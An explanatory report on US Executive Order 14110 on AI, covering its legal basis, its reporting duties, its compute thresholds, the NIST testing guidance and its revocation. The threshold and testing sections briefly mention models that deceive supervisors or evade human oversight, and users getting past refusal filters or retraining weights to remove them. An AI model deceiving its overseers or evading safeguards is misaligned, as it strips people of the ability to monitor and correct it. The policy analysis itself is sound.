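# US Executive Order 14110 on Artificial Intelligence, from Issuance to Revocation

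## What was Executive Order 14110, and what can an executive order do?

Executive Order 14110 was a directive on artificial intelligence (AI) that President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Its title was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". The order gave federal agencies more than 100 tasks and, for the first time in the United States, required the developers of the most powerful AI models to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office.

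The order could end so quickly because of the kind of instrument Biden used. US policy on AI has come in five forms, which differ in who makes them, whom they bind and how they end.

### Five instruments, from the strongest to the weakest

| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the President's signature or over a veto | Anyone within its terms, including companies and the President | Congress, by passing another statute; a court, if the statute violates the Constitution |
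| Final rule | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it | The companies or people within its scope | The agency, normally by a new round of proposal and public comment; Congress, by statute; a court |
| Executive order | The President alone | Federal agencies; private parties only where the Constitution or a statute allows it | Any later President, at once, by a new order; usually Congress, by statute; a court |
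| OMB memorandum | The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Federal agencies | OMB, by a new memorandum |
| Voluntary commitment | The companies that sign it | Nobody in law | Each company, by ceasing to honour it |

To make a final rule, an agency publishes a proposed rule, considers public comments and then publishes the binding text. Companies have no obligations under the rule until that last step. A new President can tell the agency to start repealing a final rule, but the agency has to go through the same procedure again and defend the change in court. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule under Order 14110 but never finalized it.

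An OMB memorandum ranks low because it applies only to the government's own offices, but it can have a firmer legal basis than the order that prompted it if it also draws on statutes, which do not depend on who is President. Harris and Jaikaran (2024) point out in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* that OMB wrote its March 2024 memorandum on agencies' use of AI both to help carry out Biden's order and in line with two statutes, the AI in Government Act and the Advancing American AI Act.

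### Where an order gets its force

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the President a general power to issue them. Everyone accepts that the power exists, but there is less agreement about how far it reaches. According to *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a guide from the Congressional Research Service (the research staff of the US Congress), an order has the force of law only if the President can trace it to his own constitutional powers or to a power that Congress has delegated to him.

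The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to keep a strike from stopping production. The Supreme Court held the seizure unconstitutional. Neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised it, and Congress had considered and rejected seizure as a way of settling labour disputes five years earlier. Courts now rely mostly on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts into three categories based on Congress's position. A President has the most power when he acts with Congress's express or implied authority. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is hard to predict. A President who acts against the will of Congress has only his own constitutional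 powers, minus any that Congress holds over the same matter.

Most of Order 14110 raised no difficulty under this test, since a President generally doesn't need a special statute to ask his own departments for reports and guidelines. The demands on private companies did need statutory authority, and Biden cited two laws: the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute on industry's capacity to supply national defence, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 statute on foreign transactions during a declared emergency. These put him in Jackson's strongest position only if they authorised as much as he claimed, which critics disputed in the case of the DPA.

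An executive order cannot create a crime, appropriate money, or give an agency a power that no law gives it. Congress defines federal crimes, and someone who disobeys an order risks a criminal penalty only where a statute already provides one. Congress also holds the power to spend. When Trump tried in 2017 to withhold federal grants from cities that limited their cooperation with immigration enforcement, a federal appeals court ruled against him because Congress had not let him add such conditions. Truman's mistake was to order an agency to use a power that no law gave it. Biden's order includes these limits in section 13, which makes every task subject to "applicable law" and to the money Congress provides. The section also rules out any new right that a private party could enforce against the government, so a citizen could not go to court merely because a department had missed one of the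 order's deadlines.

A company that objects to an executive order usually sues the agency that carries it out. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, applies to agencies, but the Supreme Court has held that it does not allow direct review of the President's own actions. Opponents can therefore challenge an agency's rule as well as the order itself, and a court can strike down the rule even if the order is lawful.

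An executive order stays in force after the President who issued it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a President withdraws it. Withdrawal is by far the easiest of these. Richards gives the example of a notice about union membership that George H. W. Bush ordered most federal contractors to post in 1992. Bill Clinton revoked the order in 1993, George W. Bush revoked Clinton's revocation in 2001, and Barack Obama revoked that in 2009. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* counts such orders among the most expedient tools a new President has for changing federal policy. Congress intervenes much less often, because a President who supports an order can veto a bill to override it. Richards cites an estimate that Congress has modified fewer than 4% of executive orders. Congress can also write an order's terms into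 a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia, which a President can now lift only by following the procedure in the statute.

### How the order came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model, in November 2022. Within months, AI went from a specialist concern to a regular subject of congressional hearings. The White House had two documents to build on, neither binding on companies. Its science office had published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

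In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. These included testing their models before release and protecting the models' weights, the numerical parameters that determine what a model does. No law required the companies to keep these commitments. In August, Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, indicated that executive action was being fast-tracked.

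Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, pushed for legislation, but Congress passed no general law on AI. *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says the administration issued the order because Congress could not agree on legislation. The administration relied on powers it already had, as it had done that August when it restricted US investment in Chinese military AI. The analysis also points out that policy made this way leaves understaffed agencies to implement the White House's roadmaps.

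Trump signed two executive orders on AI in his first term, one in 2019 on American leadership in the technology and one in 2020 on its use within government. Biden's order was far longer, and it was the first to extend to the companies that build AI models.

### Eight principles and a calendar

The official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), fills 36 pages of the government's daily gazette. It has thirteen sections. Section 2 lists eight principles, and sections 4 to 11 turn them into tasks in the same order:

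- Safety and security (section 4). NIST was to write guidelines for red-teaming, the structured testing that tries to make a system fail or reveal dangerous abilities. The Department of Homeland Security was to study whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
- Innovation and competition (section 5). The State Department was to speed up visas for AI specialists, and the National Science Foundation was to launch a pilot scheme giving researchers access to computing power and data.
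- Workers (section 6). The Labor Department was to publish best practices for employers who use AI.
- Equity and civil rights (section 7). The Attorney General was to report on AI in sentencing, policing and prisons.
- Consumers, patients, passengers and students (section 8). The health department was to draw up a strategy for regulating AI in drug development.
- Privacy (section 9). OMB was to examine the personal data that agencies buy from brokers.
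- The government's own use of AI (section 10). Agencies were to hire specialists and follow new OMB guidance.
- Leadership abroad (section 11). The Commerce Department was to plan for international technical standards.

Section 12 set up a White House AI Council, led by the deputy chief of staff for policy, to coordinate the order's implementation. The order gave tasks to more than 50 federal bodies, by Harris and Jaikaran's count.

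Biden set most of the order's deadlines as a number of days after he signed it. They ranged from 30 days, for an assessment of AI guidance needs in transport, to 540 days, for four new research institutes. The largest groups of deadlines fell at 90 days (28 January 2024), 180 days (27 April) and 270 days (26 July). Some tasks had no fixed date because their deadlines depended on when an earlier task was completed. For example, a report was due 240 days after signing, guidance was due 180 days after the report, and separate guidance on labelling the government's own digital content was due 180 days after that. Harris and Jaikaran calculated that the last of these deadlines fell on 21 June 2025.

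Biden's term ended 448 days after he issued the order. The labelling guidance and the research institutes were both due under the next President, and the deadline for agencies to review whether their public data could help someone build weapons of mass destruction came two days after the inauguration. Such late deadlines carry little risk in a statute, but a new President can revoke an executive order, so whether these stayed in force depended on who won the 2024 election.

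The order did not bind many of the regulators closest to the subject. Section 3 defines "agency" to exclude the independent regulatory agencies, which Congress set at some distance from the President's control. These include the Federal Communications Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition and consumer fraud. Biden could only encourage them to act. Under one sentence of section 7, for example, the Secretary of Housing "shall" issue guidance on AI in tenant screening within 180 days, while the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau "is encouraged to" do so. The deadline could therefore bind only the Secretary.

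### Duties on companies, instructions to agencies

Section 4.2 of the order mandates that large developers and cloud providers share information with the government. It contains only four of the 27 requirements that Harris and Jaikaran's tables list for section 4, and section 4 is one of eight sections. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes the order as such a mandate, and readers who knew the order from the news could easily think of it as a regulation of AI companies, but that description fits section 4.2 rather than the whole order.

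Even there Biden addressed the Secretary of Commerce, who had 90 days to require reports from two groups. The first was companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, potential "dual-use foundation models", roughly meaning large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security or public safety. These companies had to report their training activities, who held the model weights and how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests. The second group was anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster. They had to report its location and total computing power. Biden set numerical thresholds for both groups, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own.

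The order's wording on cloud computing was weaker. It told the Secretary to "propose regulations" requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make their foreign resellers verify who those customers were. Because a proposed regulation isn't binding, providers would have to report only after a final rule.

Other parts of the order sought to influence private parties without directly regulating them. For instance, agencies that fund life-science research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. This requirement did not apply to laboratories without federal funding. NIST's testing guidelines were voluntary, so a company could disregard them without breaking the law.

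The duties in section 4.2 were also limited to reporting information. A developer did not need permission to train or release a model, and a company with alarming test results met its obligation under the order by reporting them.

### First reactions

Democrats in Congress, including Senator Richard Blumenthal and Representative Ted Lieu, welcomed the order. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called it "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures". The US Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, a trade association whose members included Amazon and Meta, also objected. The industry mainly worried that the order would stifle innovation. Civil-rights groups were more supportive but had reservations. The American Civil Liberties Union liked the provisions against discrimination but was concerned about those on law enforcement and national security.

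Voters appeared to support the order. *Vast Majority of US voters of All Political Affiliations Support President Biden's Executive Order*, from the AI Policy Institute, reports that 69% supported it and 15% opposed it, with 64% of Republicans in favour. The institute is an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, and it ran the poll itself, using web panels of 1,132 registered voters with a margin of error of 3.8 points. The 54-point gap is too wide for sampling error to explain, though the choice and wording of the questions may have widened it. *There's strong bipartisan support for Biden's executive order on AI*, from the commercial pollster Ipsos, reports similar support on a narrower point, with more than 70% of both Democrats and Republicans backing the development of standards for testing whether AI systems are safe. Ipsos also described the order as directing Congress to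 act, which no executive order can do, so it is doubtful that respondents clearly understood what they were endorsing.

Critics also complained that the order did too little. It did not create a licensing system for advanced models, although Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had backed the idea. Nor did it ban any high-risk uses or require companies to disclose their training data to the public. Licensing in particular would have required the power to refuse a license, and no statute obviously gave Biden that power. Representative Don Beyer praised the order as a "comprehensive strategy for responsible innovation" but said Congress would still have to pass a law.

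## Which AI models and computing clusters had to be reported?

Section 3(k) of Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" by how it was built and what it could do, but the interim computing-power thresholds in Section 4.2(b) determined who had to report.

### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

The definition in the Federal Register has five elements, and a model has to meet all of them:

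- It has learned from broad data. A model that has seen only chest X-rays would fail here.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", meaning that the training data supplies its own answers. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, so nobody has to label the text first.
- It contains at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The order gives no exact figure, which makes a model with 12 billion a borderline case.
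- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level, or someone could easily modify it to do so, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of dangers under the last element, introduced by "such as", so other serious risks could also qualify. The first is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that only saves a trained virologist time would not fit this example. The second is a model that enables powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. The third is a model that permits "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception or obfuscation. The order doesn't specify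 who does the evading, though the usual worry is about a model that hides its behaviour from the people running it.

Safeguards do not exempt a model from the definition. A model that could answer questions about nerve agents still meets it, even if the chatbot built on that model refuses to answer them. Without this rule, a developer could have avoided the definition by adding a filter, even though users often find ways around filters and anyone with the model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

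### The interim thresholds

| What had to be reported | Threshold in section 4.2(b) |
|---|---|
| Any AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| A computing cluster | Machines in a single datacenter, networked at over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI |

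An operation is one arithmetic step, either on whole numbers (an integer operation) or on numbers with a fractional part (a floating-point operation). Biological sequence data includes DNA and protein sequences. The threshold for models trained mainly on such data is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the order gives no reason for either figure. The machines in a cluster had to be "transitively connected", which means two machines counted as linked even if the fast network joined them only through other machines.

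The separate scheme for foreign customers of US cloud providers covered a model only if training it required more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster of the size given in the table. This scheme had no lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

### How the definition and the thresholds could disagree

A model can meet a definition based on abilities but fall below a threshold based on computing power, or the reverse. A model trained with 10^26 operations might be no help to a weapon-maker or a hacker, while one trained with a tenth of that might be very good at finding software vulnerabilities. The biology threshold of 10^23 operations fits the definition especially badly, because a model trained only on protein sequences can pass it without having learned from broad data or being useful in a wide range of contexts.

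Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports on "any model" above the threshold, with no need to show that it was dangerous. The section had no provision for a dangerous model below the threshold, which the Secretary could have covered only by changing the technical conditions.

The order based its reporting threshold on computing power largely because companies had to report planned training too, and a developer cannot test the abilities of a model that does not exist yet. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) points out that developers can estimate the computing power beforehand because they plan and budget for large training runs. This may be why section 4.2(a) refers to "potential" dual-use foundation models.

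### How much computing 10^26 operations is

For a large language model, a common approximation is:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To predict each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 1 trillion (10^12) parameters on 17 trillion (1.7 × 10^13) tokens therefore takes 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. A model with 400 billion parameters would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach it.

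Heim and Koessler estimated that such a run would cost about $70 million. They assumed that an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they called rather optimistic. The estimate covers only the final training run, not salaries or preliminary experiments.

A cluster at the order's reporting threshold could train a reportable model in about a month. At its theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, it would need 10^6 seconds, or 11.6 days, to complete the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters are slower, partly because chips have to wait for data from one another. At 40% of the maximum, the same run would take 29 days.

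The two reporting requirements applied independently. A company could train a reportable model on a cluster half that size by running it for two months. A cloud provider had to report a large enough cluster even if it never used the cluster to train a large model.

The number of chips in a threshold cluster depends on how many bits, or binary digits, the chips use to store each number. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers. Heim and Koessler give the speed of Nvidia's older A100 as 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's specifications list twice that speed for 8-bit numbers, and for the H100 they list about 989 trillion operations at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Dividing 10^20 by these speeds gives the following counts:

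| Chip | Chips needed, counting 16-bit operations | Chips needed, counting 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | about 320,000 | about 160,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 101,000 | about 51,000 |

The order defined integer and floating-point operations without setting a minimum number of bits. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would therefore fall below the reporting threshold if its capacity were counted in 16-bit operations, but above it if counted in 8-bit operations. The phrase "theoretical maximum" favours counting in the fastest format the chip supports, while "for training AI" favours a format that developers actually use for training.

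Sparsity adds another factor of two. When half of the values are zero, some chips can skip the calculations that involve the zeros, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting higher speed. At that speed, about 25,000 H100s would reach the cluster threshold using 8-bit numbers. The model threshold depends less on these choices because each operation in a training run counts once, whatever the length of the numbers.

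### Which models were above the threshold

Most leading developers do not publish their training computation, so outsiders have to estimate it. These figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training operations | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.38 |
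| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | 1.5 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 4.6 |

GPT-4 was among the most capable models available when Biden signed the order, and its training used about a fifth of the computation set as the reporting threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so the threshold was a little over a year's growth above GPT-4.

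The estimates near the threshold are too rough to show whether a particular model crossed it. Epoch AI rates its GPT-4.5 figure as low-precision. It tested its method of inferring computation from benchmark scores on models whose totals were known, and the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate of that size would put GPT-4.5 over the threshold. Epoch AI's range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes values on both sides of the threshold.

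According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Grok-3 was the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations, the order's general reporting threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the month after Trump revoked the order, so on these estimates no publicly known model exceeded that threshold while the order was in force. Companies may still have had something to report, because the duty also covered ongoing and planned training. A run of Grok-3's size would take about 133 days at 40% utilization on a cluster just large enough to be reportable, so xAI had probably begun training it under Biden.

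The newest itemised count, which runs to mid-2025, lists 33 models trained with at least 10^25 operations. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, but several others, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate. In July 2026 the largest training run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Larger runs may exist, since the companies now disclose less. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Outsiders can only infer figures that a mandatory report would have given the government.

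### The conditions BIS proposed in September 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department responsible for collecting the reports, proposed its own technical conditions in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September. It kept the two main figures, 10^26 operations for a model and 10^20 per second for a cluster, and altered the details:

- The networking speed for clusters rose from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections.
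- BIS dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single datacenter. A cluster spread over several sites could now count if the links between them were fast enough.
- Cluster owners were to calculate their capacity "without sparsity". BIS still did not specify a number length, so the twofold gap between 16-bit and 8-bit counts remained.
- A multiplication followed by an addition counted as two operations. If it had counted as one, the trillion-parameter model in the example above would have come to 5.1 × 10^25 and escaped reporting.
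- "Training" included fine-tuning, the further training that developers give a model after the main run. The text did not explain whether a company had to add up successive runs on the same model.
- BIS left biological models above 10^23 operations to a separate survey.

The proposed rule would have required companies to notify BIS quarterly of "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. This would have included an enormous weather model as well as a chatbot, and the definition of a dual-use foundation model would have applied only in the questions BIS sent afterwards. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters at the time, and described all of them as well-resourced technology companies.

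### The case against compute thresholds

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) gave the fullest criticism of the thresholds, calling them "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker argues that nobody had justified choosing 10^26 over another number, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, increase with model size but already occur in models far below the threshold.

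Much of the argument is that better data and training methods let developers get more from each operation. Hooker lists small models that beat much larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training computation depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A small model trained on a great deal of text can use as many operations as a large model trained on little. The models in these examples were also trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, so they are little evidence of whether a small model could match the most advanced ones.

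Stanford HAI later reported that Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly released model, achieves results comparable to Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not judge it markedly better than the smaller GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Transformer's earlier *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended thresholds on the grounds that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation. That still holds as a rough rule over several years of progress, but computation has become a poor guide to the ranking among the leading models.

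The training total also leaves out computation spent after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it generates a long chain of reasoning or tries many answers and keeps the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the ways a model's risk can change without crossing a threshold, along with distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after the main training run can raise performance as much as 5 to 20 times more training computation would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 2 × 10^26, but its developer would not have had to report it.

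Heim and Koessler respond that regulators can set the threshold lower to leave a margin, and that such improvements also help the largest models, which would stay ahead. The second point is less persuasive now than it was in 2024. Epoch AI does not estimate the training computation of reasoning models such as o1 and o3 from their benchmark scores, because these models do so much of their computation after training.

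### The defence of compute as a first filter

According to Heim and Koessler, training computation correlates with how well a model predicts its data, which correlates with its abilities, which correlate with risk, but each of these correlations is imperfect. They therefore recommend using a computation threshold only to select models for further scrutiny, such as tests of their abilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly describes computation as a very imperfect proxy for risk that is useful because it is easy to measure.

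Whether an imperfect threshold is acceptable depends on what happens to the models above it. Under the order, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold had to do some paperwork, which BIS estimated would take all the new respondents together 5,000 hours a year. That is little for companies that spend tens of millions of dollars on a single training run. If developers had needed a licence to exceed 10^26 operations, the same rate of false alarms would have been much harder to defend.

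The models that a compute threshold misses are a more serious problem, and here the order was cruder than the European Union's AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Unlike Biden's order, it also lets the European Commission designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users, and lets a developer above the threshold try to show that its model does not pose such a risk.

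Omaar's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argues that thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects. The first point is sound, for the reasons above. The second was a minor concern at 10^26, since even Llama 3.1-405B, one of the largest openly released models of 2024, used well under half that much computation. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives companies another reason to use less computation, because doing so avoids scrutiny. Companies already have a strong financial reason to use less, so a reporting duty probably adds little incentive, except perhaps for a company anxious to keep its plans secret.

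The biology threshold is harder to justify as a filter. Heim and Koessler were unsure that it made sense, because there is little evidence that the capabilities of specialised biological models scale with computation, and data quality matters much more for them. These models also need about 100 times less computation than general-purpose ones, so a low threshold can cover many developers. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model estimated to exceed 10^23 operations.

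### Moving the threshold

Hooker instead proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically each year to catch a fixed percentile of new models, combined with an index of several risk measures. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer that draws on the essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds and a clear method of counting operations. Cohere had a commercial interest in how regulators treated smaller models, since it is a developer, Hooker led its research arm, and Aya 23 is one of its models. Even so, the 8-bit problem shows that its request for a clear counting method was justified. But a percentile threshold would catch some models every year even if all of them were safe, and a company planning a training run could not be sure of its status without knowing what its competitors were about to release.

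Without adjustment, the 10^26 threshold would have covered more models every year. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed it by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative case and 80 in its aggressive case), and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above the threshold by the end of 2028. The number of companies that had to report would probably have grown more slowly, because a few developers release many of the large models.

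The order told the Commerce Department to update its reporting conditions regularly, but it is not obvious whether the computing threshold for models should have risen or fallen. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, since the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, but cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since they would bring smaller companies within the rule. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of the $70 million run to $35 million by about 2026. BIS kept the threshold at 10^26 operations in its 2024 proposal, and Trump revoked the order before the agency had to decide whether to raise or lower it.

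## What did the order require about safety testing?

Biden's order required developers to report the results of safety tests, but it did not require them to run any. Section 2 only sets out principles for federal agencies, including that safe AI "requires robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" before systems go into use. The duty on companies is in section 4.2(a)(i)(C) and is much narrower.

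### A duty to report, without a duty to test

The clause in the Federal Register covers a model's results in "relevant AI red-team testing based on guidance developed by NIST". It also covers what the company has done to meet safety objectives, such as adding safeguards after a bad result. NIST had no such guidance in October 2023. Until it did, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects:

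- whether the model makes it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- the discovery of software vulnerabilities and the development of exploits, which are ways of attacking through them
- the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- the possibility that the model could replicate itself or spread

A company that had tested its model on biological weapons and hacking, but not on self-replication, would have had to report those two sets of results but would not have had to run the missing test. No score counted as a failure or could block a release, and the clause did not require the company to get its report to the government before the model went on sale.

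Section 3(d) defines red-teaming broadly, as a search for flaws such as harmful outputs, unexpected behaviour and risks from misuse. According to the definition, dedicated teams "most often" do this work, but it does not require outsiders, so a company could use its own staff. It is less clear whether the definition covers a routine exam on what a model knows about virology, since that measures ability rather than looking for flaws. A company that wanted to report as little as possible could have argued that such an exam did not count.

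The four subjects also only partly match the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. The interim list omits the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons named in the definition. It also lists self-replication instead of evasion of human control, so a company that caught its model deceiving its human supervisors might not have had to report it. The phrase about influencing "real or virtual events" is vague enough to cover both an AI agent that operates other software and a campaign to sway an election.

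### The guidance NIST had to write

Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developers. The section's stated purpose was to "enable" developers to carry out red-team tests and to promote consensus industry standards, and the guidelines were voluntary. NIST met the deadline for most of the work. Greenberg Traurig's *NIST Issues AI Risk Management Guidance*, a law firm's summary, counts four documents that NIST issued that day under the order, three of them final and one a draft. One of the final documents dealt with international standards. The other three documents were for developers:

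| Document | What a developer should do | Status on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile | Identify the risks that generative AI creates or worsens, and choose actions to manage them | Final |
| NIST SP 800-218A, the secure software companion | Protect the model, its training data and its weights from tampering and theft | Final |
| NIST AI 800-1, on misuse risk | Predict, measure and reduce the risk that people will deliberately use the model to cause harm | Second public draft |

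AI 600-1 is a companion to the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which divides an organisation's work on AI risk into governing, mapping, measuring and managing. The companion applies this scheme to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and lists twelve risks, ranging from false statements presented with confidence to easier access to information about weapons. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024) describes it as a guide for every sector, so it is as relevant to a hospital that installs a chatbot as to the company that trained the underlying model. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) adds that organisations can choose the actions that best suit their goals and priorities, so a developer could follow the whole document without running any particular test.

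SP 800-218A adds practices for AI models to NIST's general guide to secure software development. The security of an ordinary program depends largely on its code, but an attacker can also corrupt a model through its training data or steal it by copying its weights. SP 800-218A therefore recommends that developers check data for signs of tampering before training and restrict access to the weights. These practices relate to other parts of the reporting duty, which covered how companies protected their training runs and model weights, but they do not help a developer find out whether a model is dangerous.

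The second draft of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets out seven objectives, beginning before the developer trains the model. The developer should estimate what the model will be able to do by studying similar models already in use. It should then describe who might misuse the model, what tasks they would have to complete in sequence, and which of those the model would make easier. The draft recommends counting only the "marginal" risk, the danger the model adds to what people can already do with existing tools. A developer that relies on secrecy to prevent misuse should develop the model only once it has sufficiently addressed the risk of theft.

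Before release, the developer should test the model on tasks related to the harms the developer has identified. It can start with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and move to more expensive ones if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the model's best performance by improving the prompts, adding software tools or fine-tuning it, because an attacker could do the same. They should also keep the test questions and answers out of the training data, since a model trained on them will score too high.

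In the draft, red-teaming has the separate role of testing whether someone can get past the model's safeguards. The draft recommends that the developer give the red team a clear goal and at least as much information as an attacker would have, and consider waiving terms of service that would hinder the team. Team members should be independent of the developer and have no incentive to fail. The remaining objectives cover safeguards, monitoring after release and public disclosure.

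The U.S. AI Safety Institute let developers decide which of these practices were appropriate and acknowledged that the methods were immature. An inexpensive test may suggest a danger that disappears under realistic conditions, and few techniques exist for checking whether safeguards are adequate. SIIA, a trade association of software and information companies, had asked for practices to be labeled "aspirational" wherever technical guidance was missing. Its members had an interest in lighter expectations, but the institute's own account of the difficulties supports the request.

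NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on 15 January 2025, after more than 70 experts had commented on the first, and invited comments until 15 March. Trump revoked the order five days later, while the guidance most relevant to the reporting duty was still unfinished. The interim list of four subjects therefore probably applied for as long as the order lasted. A company could have argued that a public draft already counted as guidance, and the order does not settle the point.

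### The Energy Department's tools and testbeds

Some tests need information that NIST could not publish in a guideline. For example, a tester checking a model's advice on nuclear weapons has to know the right answer, which may be secret. Section 4.1(b) gave separate work on testing to the Energy Department, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories.

The Department of Energy had 270 days to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and "testbeds", which are facilities equipped for rigorous and repeatable testing. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical-infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess "near-term extrapolations" of AI abilities, so that they would not become outdated as soon as developers released better models.

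Section 4.1(b) also required the department to develop guardrails that would reduce these risks. The department had to consult AI companies, academics and outside evaluators, use existing solutions where possible, and do the work solely to guard against the threats. The clause did not require any developer to submit a model. It required a plan within 270 days but made implementation subject to "available appropriations", so building the testbeds depended on the department's budget.

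### How the AI Safety Institute took up testing

Section 4.1(a) of the order required NIST to launch an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI abilities that could cause harm, especially in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The order does not mention an AI safety institute, and this is its nearest provision to one. After Biden signed the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST, which took on both the testing and the misuse guidelines. In his National Security Memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024, Biden directed the institute by name to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models. The department renamed the institute in 2025.

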